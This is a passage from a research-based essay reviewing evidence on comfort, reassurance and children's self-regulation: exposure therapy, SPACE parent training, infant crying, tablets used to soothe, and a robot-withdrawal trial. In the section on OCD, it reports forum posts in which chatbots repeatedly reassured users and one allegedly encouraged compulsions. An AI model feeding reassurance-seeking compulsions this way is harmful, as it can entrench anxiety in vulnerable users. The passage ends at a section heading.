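The same question arises in therapy about safety behaviours, which are things people do to prevent or escape a feared disaster or to reduce their distress. A boy who is afraid of vomiting may sit near the door, and a girl with social anxiety may rehearse every sentence. Asking for reassurance is also a safety behaviour. Therapists see these behaviours during exposure therapy, in which patients gradually and deliberately face what they fear. Exposure is the best-supported part of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for anxious children.

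Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) reviewed the evidence and concluded that safety behaviours tend to interfere with exposure. They advise therapists to fade these behaviours as soon as patients are willing. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study in which researchers watched recordings of children's exposure sessions. Children who did more safety seeking, including repeatedly asking for verbal reassurance, improved less during treatment, and the difference was medium-sized. The most anxious children may both ask for more reassurance and be harder to treat, so the study can't show that asking held them back.

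A therapist can become a safety signal. In *Making Sense of Non-Response* (2026), researchers interviewed people with obsessive-compulsive disorder about a concentrated course of exposure therapy. One patient had not felt afraid during the exercises because the therapist made them feel safe. The researchers thought this reliance might have made it harder for some patients to bear distress alone afterwards.

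One argument for allowing some safety behaviour is that exposure is unpleasant and people avoid it. In *Safety behaviour*, Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran (2008) accepted that safety behaviour can get in the way of treatment, but they objected to banning it outright. They cited experiments in which people lost their fear even though they could escape or wear protective gear, and argued for judicious use, especially early in treatment. A child who refuses to go to school might agree to go if she can text her father at lunchtime. She then gets some practice at being in school, and he can stop the texts later.

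A 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues found no convincing evidence for either removing or adding safety behaviours during exposure. This may be partly because the term covers both precautions that rule out a threat and ones that only make it bearable, and laboratory work suggests that these have different effects. Both sides want the patient to end up without the safety behaviour, so they disagree mainly about when to remove it.

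The girl's chatbot taught her slow breathing, a relaxation technique also used in treatment. *When Attempts to Help Backfire* (Dunning, Khan and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial that compared therapy centred on exposure with relaxation training for anxious young people. In the exposure group, 57.3% responded to treatment, compared with 19.2% in the relaxation group. Symptoms fell in both groups, but more than twice as fast with exposure. Relaxation was therefore a much weaker treatment for an anxiety disorder, but there was no sign that it made the average young person worse.

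### Training parents to reassure less

Accommodation, such as answering the same worried question ten times, is the family's version of a safety behaviour. *Frequency and Correlates of Fathers' Accommodation in Pediatric Anxiety Disorders* found that it was common among fathers of children with anxiety disorders. Researchers had usually asked mothers instead.

Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) is a treatment designed to reduce accommodation without making parents colder. The therapist never sees the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes twelve weekly one-hour sessions. Parents first learn to respond supportively, by acknowledging that the child is afraid and expressing confidence that she can cope. They then choose one accommodation to cut, plan in detail how to do it, and tell the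 child about the plan in a letter. Once they have reduced it, they choose another.

A father using SPACE might tell his daughter that he will answer her question about the test once each evening. When she asks again, he kindly says that he can see she is scared and that he knows she can handle it, but he no longer relieves her fear by repeating the answer.

In 2020 Lebowitz and colleagues published a randomised noninferiority trial of SPACE with 124 anxious children. In one group the parents received SPACE, and in the other the children received CBT. SPACE reduced the children's anxiety about as well as CBT did, and was not worse by more than a margin set beforehand. The children in the SPACE group got better, although no therapist had taught them anything, because their parents had changed how they responded.

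This trial is the closest this field has come to testing what happens when a real helper no longer soothes an anxious child every time. No group went untreated, so some of the improvement may have come with time, although CBT has beaten waiting lists and placebo treatments in other trials. In SPACE, parents both accommodate less and express more confidence in the child, so the trial can't show which change helped, or whether cutting reassurance without the added support would have worked.

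Later studies add only limited evidence. Ghodrat, Aghebati and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the effectiveness of online supportive parenting intervention (SPACE)*, randomly assigned 49 Iranian parents of children aged 6 to 9 to SPACE or another parenting programme, so this trial also lacked an untreated group. *Tele-SPACE* (2025) followed 50 mothers who took SPACE in groups by video at a public clinic. Afterwards, the mothers reported that they accommodated less and that their children were less anxious, and the children reported less separation anxiety. This study had no comparison group, so it mainly shows that families will take the treatment in this form.

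### A chatbot that always answers

The harm from reassurance is clearest in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have distressing, unwanted thoughts, called obsessions, and do things to reduce the distress, called compulsions. Asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. It helps briefly, then the doubt returns and the person asks again. A child who fears failing a test eventually gets a mark, but someone with OCD who fears he is secretly a bad person can keep asking, because no event will prove that he isn't.

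For *Reassurance Robots*, Barkhuff (2026) read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for people with OCD. In 31, the writers described using AI for compulsions, by asking it for reassurance, confessing to it or having it make decisions. Several had turned to a chatbot to avoid repeatedly asking family or friends. One suspected that friends thought the OCD had improved, when the questions were now going to ChatGPT.

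That post points to a difficulty for treatments like SPACE. Parents can agree to answer a question once and then stop, but they may not know that their child is still asking it on her phone. They could mistake the quieter evenings for progress while she gets as much reassurance as before, or more.

Posters also described why a chatbot is harder to give up than a search engine. A search gives general information, whereas a chatbot answers the exact doubt in the person's own words, and then the next one. A friend eventually gets impatient, and Wang (2026), in a student thesis, notes that a friend might point out that she has already answered the question, while a chatbot may confirm the answer again. But chatbots were not consistent. One poster reported that ChatGPT had refused to give more reassurance, another that AI had encouraged compulsions, and some said that its reassurance reliably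 got them out of a spiral.

Barkhuff coded the posts alone and did not pick them at random, and people who post about AI on an OCD forum are likely to have strong feelings about it. She also left out posts whose writers said they were under 18. Her study shows that this use of chatbots exists and how adults describe it, but it can't show how common it is or whether it made anyone's OCD worse.

Many clinicians expect constant reassurance from AI to keep people anxious. The OCD Center of Los Angeles cites a 2026 paper by Friars and Flynn, who suggest that limitless, personalised answers may feed the cycle of reassurance seeking. *Why Using ChatGPT or AI for OCD Reassurance Can Make OCD Worse*, on ftpsych.ca, raises the same concern but says that research on ChatGPT and OCD is still emerging. The psychologist Logan Smith has been recruiting people for a study, *OCD, Suicide, AI*, to test whether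 those who seek more reassurance from AI have more severe symptoms. Even a clear link would not show whether the reassurance seeking or the severe symptoms came first. For now the warning is based mostly on what clinicians know about reassurance from people. It seems reasonable for OCD, since the cycle does not depend on who answers.

### Ordinary worry

Most children who are nervous before a test have no disorder. Clinicians diagnose an anxiety disorder when fear is out of proportion, persists, and gets in the way of school, friendships or family life. Dunning and colleagues estimate that 32% of young people have had one by the age of 18. The trials of exposure and SPACE recruited children with diagnoses, so their results may not apply to the other two thirds.

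The shock experiments do suggest that the same mechanism can affect healthy people. van Dis, Krypotos and colleagues (2022), in *Safety behaviors toward innocuous stimuli can maintain or increase threat beliefs*, found that taking precautions against a harmless cue can keep people believing that it is dangerous. In about a quarter of people, the belief grew stronger. Researchers had created these fears in a laboratory, though, so the findings don't show that people with everyday worries would benefit from dropping their precautions. PsyPost's *Anxiety research engaging safety behavior prevention without clinical need may backfire* summarises a study suggesting that dropping them may not make these people less anxious.

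Comfort does not seem to be generally harmful, even for children with a diagnosis. In supportive therapy, a therapist mainly listens and sympathises, without systematically pushing the child to face the fear. Dunning and colleagues worry that this could prolong anxiety in some cases, but about half of the anxious children who received it in a large study improved meaningfully. They also acknowledge that direct evidence of harm is limited. In a review of 132 psychotherapy studies, only 28 included a systematic assessment of harm, and only one of those was about childhood anxiety disorders.

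They borrow four warning signs from the psychologists Hoffman and Chu to tell useful coping from safety seeking. A habit is probably safety seeking if it stops a child from discovering that her fear was mistaken, takes up too much of her attention, makes her believe it is what keeps her safe, or has become excessive or rigid. Their example is a child who listens to music when schoolwork makes him anxious. He is coping if he takes a short break with a song and goes back to the hard problem, but avoiding if he spends the evening looking for new songs or believes he can't study without them.

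The girl's chatbot passes this check if she writes to it on a few bad nights, does the breathing and goes to sleep, then some weeks later tries it without the chatbot. It fails if she writes before every test, keeps asking whether she will really pass, and turns down the school camp because she would have to leave her phone at home.

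## Does reliable comfort from parents make children more or less able to cope alone?

The girl's parents had comforted her thousands of times before she had a phone. If reliable comfort stops a child learning to calm down, children with the most responsive parents should cope worst alone. Some findings seem to support this. Toddlers whose mothers kept them busy were more upset once the mothers stopped, and children with controlling parents managed their feelings less well three years later. But in other studies, babies whose mothers responded quickly cried less as they grew, and adults who could rely on a partner did more on their own. The researchers were often studying different kinds of help, however, and some of the best-known results are weaker than they look.

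### Six minutes with a present out of reach

Grolnick, Kurowski and colleagues (1998), in *Mothers' Strategies for Regulating Their Toddlers' Distress*, studied 140 toddlers aged 12 to 32 months. In a single visit, each child waited six minutes for a wrapped present and six minutes for a plate of snacks, which an experimenter left in view on a shelf. During one wait, the mother could do anything except fetch the item. During the other, she had to stay in her chair and could respond if the child came to her, but she could not start an interaction. This tested a mild withdrawal of comfort, since she was still in the room.

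Raters noted every five seconds what each mother did when she was free to help, and other raters scored how upset her child looked and sounded. The researchers then compared these actions with how upset each child was when the mother held back. They measured the connection on a scale where 0 means none and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| What the mother did when free to help | Correlation with the child's distress when she held back | The same, allowing for age and for distress while she was free to help |
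|---|---|---|
| Kept a game going | −0.06 | 0.24 |
| Told the child the wait would soon be over | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Went on holding or hugging the child | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Stayed passive | −0.20 | −0.26 |

More reassurance from mothers was linked to more distress later, but this link almost vanished once the researchers allowed for mothers giving more reassurance to toddlers who were already upset. After the same adjustment, the link between hugging and later distress was no longer reliable. Keeping a game going was still linked to more distress, and staying passive to less. Both links are weak, since a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the differences between children. Starting a game had no reliable link with later distress. Grolnick and colleagues concluded that responding to distress does no harm, but that mothers undermine a child's own efforts if they continue after the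 child has stopped needing them.

The result for games may be partly a product of adjusting for distress during the first wait. Before that adjustment, the correlation was close to zero. Games calm toddlers while they last, and children whose mothers kept one going were less upset during that wait. If two toddlers are equally calm while one's mother plays with her and the other's sits quietly, the first is probably more easily upset, because she needed a game to become that calm. She will then cry more when her mother stops, even if the game did her no harm. The adjustment compares children like these two, so it can make harmless soothing look harmful.

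The result for passive mothers is more reliable because it appeared before the adjustment. Still, a mother may be passive because she knows her child copes well. Grolnick and colleagues also considered that active mothers might be trying to prevent tantrums they had learned to expect, or that the sudden change in the mothers' behavior upset their children. The families were mostly white and highly educated, so other parents and toddlers might behave differently.

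### Controlling parents at two, problems at ten

Perry, Dollar and colleagues (2018), in *Childhood self-regulation as a mechanism*, followed 422 children from age 2 to age 10. They observed the children with their parents at 2, and in the laboratory at 5 they observed how well the children regulated emotion and held back impulses. Children with more controlling parents at 2 did less well on both skills at 5. Children with weaker skills at 5 reported more emotional and school problems at 10, and their teachers rated them as less socially skilled and less productive.

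In Neuroscience News' *Helicopter Parenting May Negatively Affect Emotional Well-Being and Behavior of Children*, Perry describes parents who kept telling toddlers what to play with, how to play with it and how to tidy up, or who were too strict and demanding. Some children became defiant, and others seemed apathetic or frustrated. The press called this helicopter parenting, though that term suggests a parent who rushes to soothe every tear. A co-author, Shanahan (2019), in *Toddlers with overbearing parents may have problems later on*, gives the example of a parent who takes a two-year-old away from a squabble before he can settle it himself. This is closer to the practice argument, because the parent removes a chance to deal with frustration, but it isn't comfort. Perry advises parents to help children find ways of coping, such as deep breathing or going somewhere quiet.

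Parental control at age 2 may also have less effect on problems at age 10 than the eight-year span suggests. The effect is indirect, so its size is found by multiplying the strengths of the two steps. If each were 0.2, for example, the effect by that route would be only 0.04.

Difficult children also lead their parents to be more controlling. A mother whose two-year-old throws his toys has more reason to give orders, and he may have trouble with his temper at 5 whatever she does. Perry and colleagues adjusted for how well children were doing at 5 when predicting how they would do at 10. That helps with the later years, but it cannot explain why some parents were more controlling when their children were 2. Parents and children also share genes, so an anxious mother may both hover over her daughter and pass on a tendency to worry.

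In *Externalizing symptoms, effortful control, and intrusive parenting*, Eisenberg, Taylor and colleagues (2015) tested whether mothers' intrusiveness affects children's effortful control and whether effortful control affects intrusiveness. Effortful control is the ability to hold back a first reaction and steer one's attention. They assessed 231 children at about 30, 42 and 54 months. Children with more effortful control had less intrusive mothers a year later, and children with less intrusive mothers had more effortful control a year later, even after the researchers allowed for earlier levels. In a dissertation at Arizona State University, Xu pooled 2,506 effect sizes from 271 studies of parenting and effortful control and found small to moderate effects in each direction.

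Older children show a similar pattern. Rogers, Memmott-Elison and colleagues (2019), in *Perceived parental psychological control predicts intraindividual decrements in self-regulation throughout adolescence*, found that self-regulation declined more in adolescents who felt their parents controlled them psychologically, for example through guilt. They also found that adolescents had some effects on their parents.

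Parents seem to respond differently to fearful children than to defiant ones. Liu and Hayden observed 409 children and found that those who were warier of new people and things at 3 had parents who gave them more structure at 5. Rubin and his colleagues (1999) asked parents about their children's shyness at 2 and again at 4. Parents who saw their child as shy at 2 encouraged independence less at 4, but less encouragement at 2 did not predict more shyness at 4. An anxious ten-year-old with a protective father may therefore have been anxious before the father became protective.

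### Answering a crying baby

Many parents have heard that picking up a crying baby will spoil it. As with reassurance, the comfort would reward the crying, so the baby would cry more.

Bell and Ainsworth (1972), in *Infant Crying and Maternal Responsiveness*, studied 26 mothers and babies throughout the first year. According to Hubbard and van IJzendoorn, observers visited each home for about four hours every three weeks and took notes that they later wrote up. Bell and Ainsworth reported that babies whose mothers responded promptly and consistently came to cry less often and for less time, and developed more ways of communicating without crying. Holding the baby was the best way to stop a bout of crying, but how quickly the mother came mattered more for how much the baby cried in later months.

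With 26 pairs, a few unusual families could have produced the pattern. Measuring a mother's delay by how long her baby cries before she comes is also a problem, because the measured delay can't be longer than the crying. A mother whose baby stops after thirty seconds can't be recorded as taking ten minutes. Long crying can therefore make a mother look slow even if slowness has no effect on crying. Critics raised statistical objections of this kind in 1977, and Ainsworth and Bell replied that they had never meant to settle the matter.

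Hubbard and van IJzendoorn repeated the study in the Netherlands with 50 mother-baby pairs, wireless microphones and about 22 hours of observation per family (*Maternal Unresponsiveness and Infant Crying Across the First 9 Months*, 1991). They also measured the share of crying episodes each mother ignored altogether, which avoids the problem. Babies whose mothers ignored more episodes in roughly the first three months cried less often in the next three. After adjusting for earlier crying, one standard deviation more ignoring predicted 0.4 standard deviations fewer crying bouts. Ignoring had no such effect in the following three months, and slow responses did not explain why some babies cried for longer. The observers had expected the opposite result, so they are unlikely to have biased the records towards this one.

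The babies may have learned to settle themselves, or they may have learned that calling was useless. *Theory-guided Therapeutic Function of Music* (Sena Moore and Hanson-Abromeit, 2015) describes babies who stop seeking an adult when crying doesn't work and cope by distraction, avoidance or numbing. Such a baby would be quiet but still upset. Spangler and Grossmann (1993) found something like this in one-year-olds who showed little distress when their mothers left the room, but whose heart rates and stress hormones suggested that they were upset.

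Van IJzendoorn and Hubbard (2000), in *Are infant crying and maternal responsiveness ... related to infant-mother attachment at 15 months?*, tested the Dutch babies with the Strange Situation, in which a mother briefly leaves her child in an unfamiliar room and then returns. Psychologists call children avoidant if they turn away from or ignore their mother when she comes back. The avoidant children's mothers had been the quickest to respond to crying, although on the numbing account they should have been the slowest. The researchers suggested that some "benign neglect" of fussing lets babies learn to deal with mild distress, while serious distress still calls for a prompt response.

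Bilgin and Wolke (2020) asked 178 mothers how often they left their babies to "cry it out", and followed the babies to 18 months. They found no harm to attachment or behaviour, and babies who had been left to cry in the early months cried for less time at 18 months. The sample could have missed small harms, and the measure relied on mothers' own reports. A mother may say that she lets her baby cry it out when she has only ignored some grumbling.

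A randomised trial gives better evidence about the longer term. Price and colleagues (2012) studied 326 Australian babies whose parents had reported sleep problems at seven months. Nurses taught one group of parents to fade their help at bedtime, gradually doing less to get the baby to sleep. When the children were six, the researchers could reassess only about two thirds of them. They found no differences between the groups in emotional health, behaviour, sleep or closeness to parents, so there was no sign that early practice at settling alone had made the children better at handling emotion or had harmed them.

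### Someone to go back to

Attachment researchers explain why prompt comfort might make a child more independent. They call a parent a secure base when the child goes exploring knowing she can return, and a safe haven when she comes back upset and the parent calms her. According to Paley and Hajal, a good safe haven makes the child ready to explore again. Ainsworth (1979) reported that the mothers of securely attached babies had responded more sensitively to their babies' signals throughout the first year, and suggested that this taught the babies what to expect. A child who expects help can put less effort into making sure it comes.

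If that is right, responding to distress should matter more than being attentive in general. Leerkes, Blankson and O'Brien (2009) tested the two separately by observing 376 mothers with their six-month-old babies. Children whose mothers had responded sensitively to their distress tended to have fewer behaviour problems and better social skills at two to three years old, but mothers' sensitivity at other times did not predict these outcomes. Among babies who were easily upset, those whose mothers handled distress sensitively also regulated their emotions better later. This doesn't fit the practice argument well, since these babies had the most to learn about calming down and did better with more help.

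The studies of secure attachment share a weakness with Perry's, because an easy baby may make a mother more responsive. In *The Influence of Temperament and Mothering on Attachment and Exploration*, van den Boom (1994) addressed this by choosing babies who had been irritable soon after birth and randomly assigning some of their mothers to three months of training in responding to them. By nine months, the trained mothers were more responsive than the others. Their babies cried less, explored more and were better at soothing themselves, and more of them were securely attached at a year old. The trained mothers also became more attentive and stimulating, so comfort may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, this experiment is the best evidence here that responsive care helps early self-soothing rather than hindering it.

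For preschoolers, the evidence is again correlational. In *Maternal Support in Preschool and Child Behavior Problems*, Sadri and Yates (2024) observed 250 mothers from varied backgrounds with their four-year-olds. Children whose mothers were more supportive made larger gains in recognising and naming emotions. A child who can tell that she is frightened may find it easier to choose something to do about it, though naming a feeling is very different from calming it.

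Brooke Feeney (2007) used the term "dependency paradox" for the idea that accepting someone's dependence makes that person more independent. Her two studies of adult couples combined questionnaires, observation, an experiment with help on a laboratory task and a six-month follow-up. People whose partners accepted their need for support functioned more independently and made more progress towards their own goals over the six months. Couples are a poor stand-in for children, since adults already have most of their regulation skills. But her results count against the idea that people will lean on help simply because someone reliably offers it.

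### Learning from small failures

The psychologist Edward Tronick and the paediatrician Donald Winnicott both thought that children learn from a caregiver's failures, although they meant different kinds of failure.

Tronick filmed mothers playing face to face with their babies. Even in ordinary, happy pairs, mother and baby were in matching states only about 30% of the time. A mother might smile just as her baby needed to look away. Then one of them would adjust and they would match again, which Tronick called repair. In his view, babies learn from many repairs that bad moments pass and that they can do something about them.

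He tested part of this with the still-face procedure, in which the mother suddenly stops responding and keeps her face blank for a couple of minutes. Gianino and Tronick (1988) found that babies who had experienced more repairs in ordinary play tried harder to get their mothers to respond again, for example by smiling at them. Jaffe, Beebe and colleagues (2001) measured how closely mothers and four-month-olds coordinated the timing of their sounds. Moderate coordination predicted secure attachment at a year, but very tight coordination did not. That fits the idea that perfect matching isn't ideal, but a mother may also track her baby closely because something is already wrong. Neither result shows that the repairs themselves taught the babies to cope.

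Winnicott's idea is closer to fading. In a 1953 paper, he wrote that a good enough mother begins by adapting almost completely to her baby's needs, then adapts less and less as the baby becomes able to deal with her failure to meet them. He based this on years of seeing mothers and children, without measurements or comparison groups. Grolnick and colleagues recorded part of the change he described. Mothers started fewer games with older toddlers, and the older toddlers started more themselves. Nobody has tested whether a child fails to learn when a mother doesn't step back. A test would need parents who kept adapting completely, and there may not be any.

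The mothers in the Dutch crying study ignored a little over 40% of crying episodes, some of which lasted only a few seconds. They were busy, tired or out of earshot, or they thought the baby would stop. Winnicott's good enough mother hardly needs to plan her failures, because they happen often in ordinary life. Studies of responsive parents therefore compare children who got a lot of comfort with children who got less, and both groups often had to cope without it. On the weak reading of the practice argument, even the most responsive parents probably leave children enough of these moments. These studies provide little evidence about the effects of a helper who answers every time.

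In a 1958 paper, Winnicott also suggested that children learn to be alone while someone is with them. For example, a toddler playing on the floor may forget that her mother is there, but can still reach her if anything goes wrong. The mothers in Grolnick's study who sat quietly while their toddlers waited did something similar, and their children later coped somewhat better. If Winnicott was right, a child can practise regulating her emotions without help while the helper is still there, as long as the helper does nothing for a while.

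### What separates helpful comfort from harmful comfort

Age is the simplest way to reconcile these findings. Most of the favourable findings about prompt comfort come from babies, who can do little for themselves, and the unfavourable ones begin with toddlers, who can do more. A meta-analysis, *Child Distress Expression and Regulation Behaviors*, gives some support to this explanation. In five studies of children in their third year, those who turned their attention away from what upset them tended to be less distressed (a correlation of −0.30). In eleven studies of babies in their first year, turning to a parent had no overall connection with distress. So two-year-olds have a method of their own that seems worth practising, although the correlation may arise because calmer children find it easier to look away.

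Comforting babies but holding back from older children fits the evidence poorly. *Mothers' Regulation Strategies in Response to Toddlers' Affect* (2004) reports that when mothers did more to regulate their toddlers' emotions at 30 months, the children later reacted more appropriately to a disappointment. Help at 18 months had no such connection. If older toddlers gained only from being left to cope alone, the result should have been the reverse. The four-year-olds Sadri and Yates studied and the adults Feeney studied also did better with support. Age probably changes which kind of help is useful more than whether help is useful.

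How upset the child is explains more. A whimpering baby may settle within a minute, while a screaming one probably can't. This fits van IJzendoorn and Hubbard's suggestion about fussing, Leerkes's finding that sensitivity to real distress matters most, and Grolnick's worry about mothers who keep comforting a child who is already calm. It also fits Thompson's view that quick comfort can support a baby's own efforts. However, van IJzendoorn and Hubbard made their suggestion after their results had surprised them, and they couldn't test it on the data from their 1991 study because they had counted any cry of at least five seconds without separating fussing from screaming.

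Whether the child asked for help could also matter. A baby's cry is a request, and Feeney studied partners who accepted an existing need, whereas the controlling parents in Perry's study stepped in unasked. Grolnick and colleagues cite Nachmias and colleagues (1996), who found that wary toddlers had more trouble regulating themselves if their mothers were intrusive in a new situation. Grolnick's own study found no link between games the toddler had started and later distress, after adjusting for age and earlier upset.

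This explanation doesn't hold for clinical anxiety. When an anxious child asks for the tenth time whether she will pass a test, answering her is accommodation, which parents in SPACE learn to reduce. Some unrequested help is also good for children, as when a father notices that his son has gone quiet and sits down beside him. Forcing help on a child who is managing seems to be a mistake, but giving help whenever she asks isn't always right either.

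What happens after the comfort may matter more than who asked for it. A father can calm his daughter and then drive her to the test, or calm her by letting her stay at home. Both may feel equally kind to her that morning, but only the first sends her back to what frightened her. The parents Perry described as controlling ended the squabble or did the tidying themselves, so the child had nothing left to solve. A parent acting as a safe haven calms the child so that she can go back and try again. This distinction also fits the clinical cases that cannot be sorted by who asked, because accommodation usually helps a child avoid something or spares her from living with a doubt.

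Some evidence from school-age children fits this pattern. *Parents' reactions to children's negative emotions* (1996) reports that third to sixth graders tended to cope better if their mothers responded to upset by helping with the problem behind it. Children whose mothers played the feelings down tended to cope by avoiding things. However, the parents were reporting their own behaviour, and children who cope well may be easier to help. The effect of dismissing feelings also varies between families. Paley and Hajal cite research that linked it to poorer regulation among European American children but not among Black or Latin American children, perhaps because some of their parents are preparing them for people who will punish them for showing anger.

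The distinction works less well for babies. A hungry baby has nothing to go back to, and a parent is right to remove the problem by feeding him. The distinction also cannot explain why ignored babies in the Netherlands cried less often, for which the difference between fussing and real distress is still the better guess. An experiment with eleven-year-olds before a test would be fairly simple. Parents in both groups would give the same amount of comfort, but only one group would then help their children return to what they were afraid of. If the comfort itself were the trouble, both groups of children should later cope equally badly alone.

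## What happens when a screen or a robot does the soothing?

Many parents use a phone or tablet to calm an upset child. *Cure for tantrums?* (Konok, Binet and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which 65% of parents used mobile devices to keep a child calm in public places. Like an AI companion, a tablet or a small home robot replaces a person as the source of calm, and it works at any hour. Neither is much like a chatbot to talk to, but researchers have followed children who had these devices, and in one trial they took the robot away.

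### Tablets and tantrums

Konok and colleagues surveyed 265 Canadian parents in 2020, when their children were about three and a half, and again a year later. Parents reported how often they used media to calm their upset child, and rated the child's anger, impulsivity and effortful control. The researchers split the parents into two groups by how often they used media this way, with 38% in the group that did so regularly or frequently.

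Children whose parents regularly calmed them with a device were angrier a year later than other children who had started out equally angry. The standardised effect was small (0.128). The difference was about 0.3 points on a 1-to-7 anger scale, or a quarter of a standard deviation. These children also had lower effortful control (−0.108) but were no more impulsive. These figures are adjusted for family income, the parents' education and stress, and the child's total screen time.

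Konok and colleagues concluded that calming children with devices hinders self-regulation. But children's anger may also lead parents to use devices. According to the paper's abstract, anger at the first survey predicted more calming by device at the second, but the evidence in the results is less certain. The estimate was 0.159, and if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least that large about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

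A single question measured parents' use of devices for calming, and the same parent usually answered all the questions. An exhausted parent might both reach for the tablet more often and rate her child as angrier, and a questionnaire about stress would only partly account for this. The first survey took place during a Covid lockdown, when few families were living normally. Parents who dropped out before the second survey had also tended to use devices for calming more than those who stayed.

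The study also measured anger rather than anxiety. One question, for example, was whether the child gets angry when told to go to bed. A child may have either problem without the other, so the study is relevant to the practice argument only if children learn to manage anger and fear in much the same way.

### Which children are at risk?

The paediatrician Jenny Radesky and colleagues published a similar study in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Over six months, finishing just before the pandemic, they surveyed the parents of 422 children aged 3 to 5 on three occasions. Boys whose parents used devices more for calming at the second survey were more emotionally reactive at the third, meaning more prone to sudden changes of mood (standardised effect 0.20). Among very active, impulsive children, more use of devices for calming predicted more reactivity (0.11), and more reactivity predicted more use of devices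 for calming (0.13).

In Mostafavi's *Frequently using digital devices to soothe young children may backfire*, Radesky explains this as a habit that both child and parent want to repeat, because the child gets a cartoon and the parent gets some quiet. She also makes a version of the practice argument, that the more often parents use devices, the less practice they and their children get with other ways of coping. She accepts that parents will sometimes hand over a phone, such as on a journey, and objects only to making it the regular method. This puts her close to the weak reading of the argument.

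Other studies have found different patterns. Konok and colleagues describe a study by Gordon-Hacker and Gueron-Sela in which calming children with devices predicted more negative emotion only in those who had shown little of it at the start, whereas Radesky's results pointed to children who were already intense. The review *Problematic Digital Technology Use Measures in Children Aged 0 to 6 Years* summarises a study by Gueron-Sela and colleagues that found no link between calming children with devices during lockdown and behaviour problems afterwards. The studies used different ages and measures, so they may not conflict, but researchers can't yet tell parents which children are at risk.

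Better measures would help. *Does Parental Media Soothing Lead to the Risk of Callous–Unemotional Behaviors* used seven questions, covering outings, bedtime and moments of upset. Comparing each child with herself at different ages would also help, because it removes lasting differences between families, such as a parent's patience. Fitzpatrick, Pan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Early-Childhood Tablet Use and Outbursts of Anger* for children from three and a half to five and a half, but they measured tablet use in general, much of which has nothing to do with soothing.

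### Lost practice or rewarded tantrums

Even if tablets do make children angrier, the cause may be reward rather than lost practice. A boy who gets a cartoon whenever he screams may learn that screaming works, in which case biscuits would have the same effect as a tablet. This explanation doesn't fit the eleven-year-old girl with her chatbot well, because she has her phone whether or not she is frightened.

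The tablet's effect also depends on what it replaces. A three-year-old in a rage rarely settles by himself. Without the tablet, his father would probably have picked him up or said, "You're cross because your tower fell over." The tablet may therefore replace co-regulation more often than it replaces practice at calming down alone. If the boy would have learned from his father's words and methods, his problem is that he got worse help rather than too much help.

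Radesky's advice fits this explanation. She suggests that parents name the child's feeling, offer a hug or some putty to squeeze, or teach the child to hit a pillow instead of a person. She doesn't recommend leaving a preschooler to calm down alone. None of the screen studies compared giving a child a tablet with giving no help at all.

She also says that a distracting device doesn't teach a skill. Distraction can be useful, though, and toddlers who turn away from what upsets them tend to be less distressed. The difference may be whether the child shifts his own attention. When a father puts a cartoon in front of his son, the boy doesn't have to notice that he is upset or think of something else to look at.

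### Eight weeks without the penguin

In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed a robot from some homes and left it in others. They recruited 40 autistic children in China, aged 5 to 9, who had used the robot, called Qrobot, for no more than three months. Qrobot is shaped like a penguin and stands on a desk. It responds to spoken commands, tells stories, runs quizzes and shows pictures of faces so that children can name the feelings. It is an ordinary consumer product, and no therapist told the families how to use it.

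After a first round of tests, the researchers randomly assigned 20 children to keep the robot and 20 to go without it for eight weeks. Parents in the second group put the robot out of sight and reach. The researchers tested the children again after four and eight weeks. At eight weeks, they had usable results for 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had gone without it. Most of the children who kept it used it daily or almost daily.

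| Measure | Kept the robot: start | Kept: end | Lost the robot: start | Lost: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, rated by guardian | 37.8 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| Anxiety and depression, rated by child | 64.0 | 40.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 |
| Social motivation, rated by guardian | 35.1 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by guardian | 37.4 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 40.6 |
| Reading feelings from photographs of eyes (out of 28) | 13.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 16.6 |

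Children who kept the robot became less anxious but less interested in people. Those who lost it stayed about as anxious as before, but became more sociable and better at reading feelings. Guardians described a similar contrast in interviews. One boy without the robot began bringing picture books to his mother and asking her to read. Another boy, who still had it, could answer its questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his little sister cried.

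Meng and colleagues call their explanation a "comfort trap". An easy, predictable companion lowers anxiety, so a child has less reason to put up with the uncertainty of dealing with people. They present this as a hypothesis, since they didn't measure how well the children tolerated uncertainty.

### How far to trust the robot trial

The differences are suspiciously large. After one group had spent only eight weeks without the robot, the two groups' social motivation differed by 1.75 standard deviations. Guardians knew whether their child had lost the robot, and those who had put it away may have been looking for improvement. That can't explain the gap of more than one standard deviation on the eye test, which the children took themselves. The children who lost the robot also had a longer history of autism, averaging 21 months compared with 15, but the results barely changed when the researchers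 allowed for this.

A second report makes the figures harder to trust. *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes what is evidently the same trial, with the same robot and some of the same quotations from parents. But it lists 21 children in the group without the robot and gives that group a final social motivation score of 37.2 instead of 41.2, which would roughly halve the improvement. Both reports put this group ahead. For the social motivation questionnaire, the second report cites a scale designed for athletes. That may be a citation error, but it leaves some doubt about what guardians were rating.

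After the robot was gone, eleven guardians said they had started doing more with their child, such as reading or playing outside, and nine said their child spent more time on tablets or television. The children may have become more sociable because their guardians were spending more time with them, and not necessarily because they were practising anything alone. The researchers had no usage logs, so they couldn't check whether the children who used the robot most had changed most.

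Nobody measured whether children could calm themselves without help, which is the main gap for the practice argument. Social motivation is different, because a child can want company and still be unable to calm down without it. The trial supports a related worry, that a soothing device can draw a child away from people.

The anxiety scores give the argument little support either. Children who used the robot almost every day became less anxious over the eight weeks, and one mother said her son's tantrums had shortened from over half an hour to about twenty minutes. Those who lost the robot showed no lasting rise in anxiety. One boy asked a few times where it had gone and adapted after about a week. If a few months with the robot had made these children dependent on it for calm, their anxiety would probably have risen when they lost it. However, the researchers had chosen children who had not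 had it for long, partly to avoid taking it from children who had come to depend on it.

### What a good withdrawal test needs

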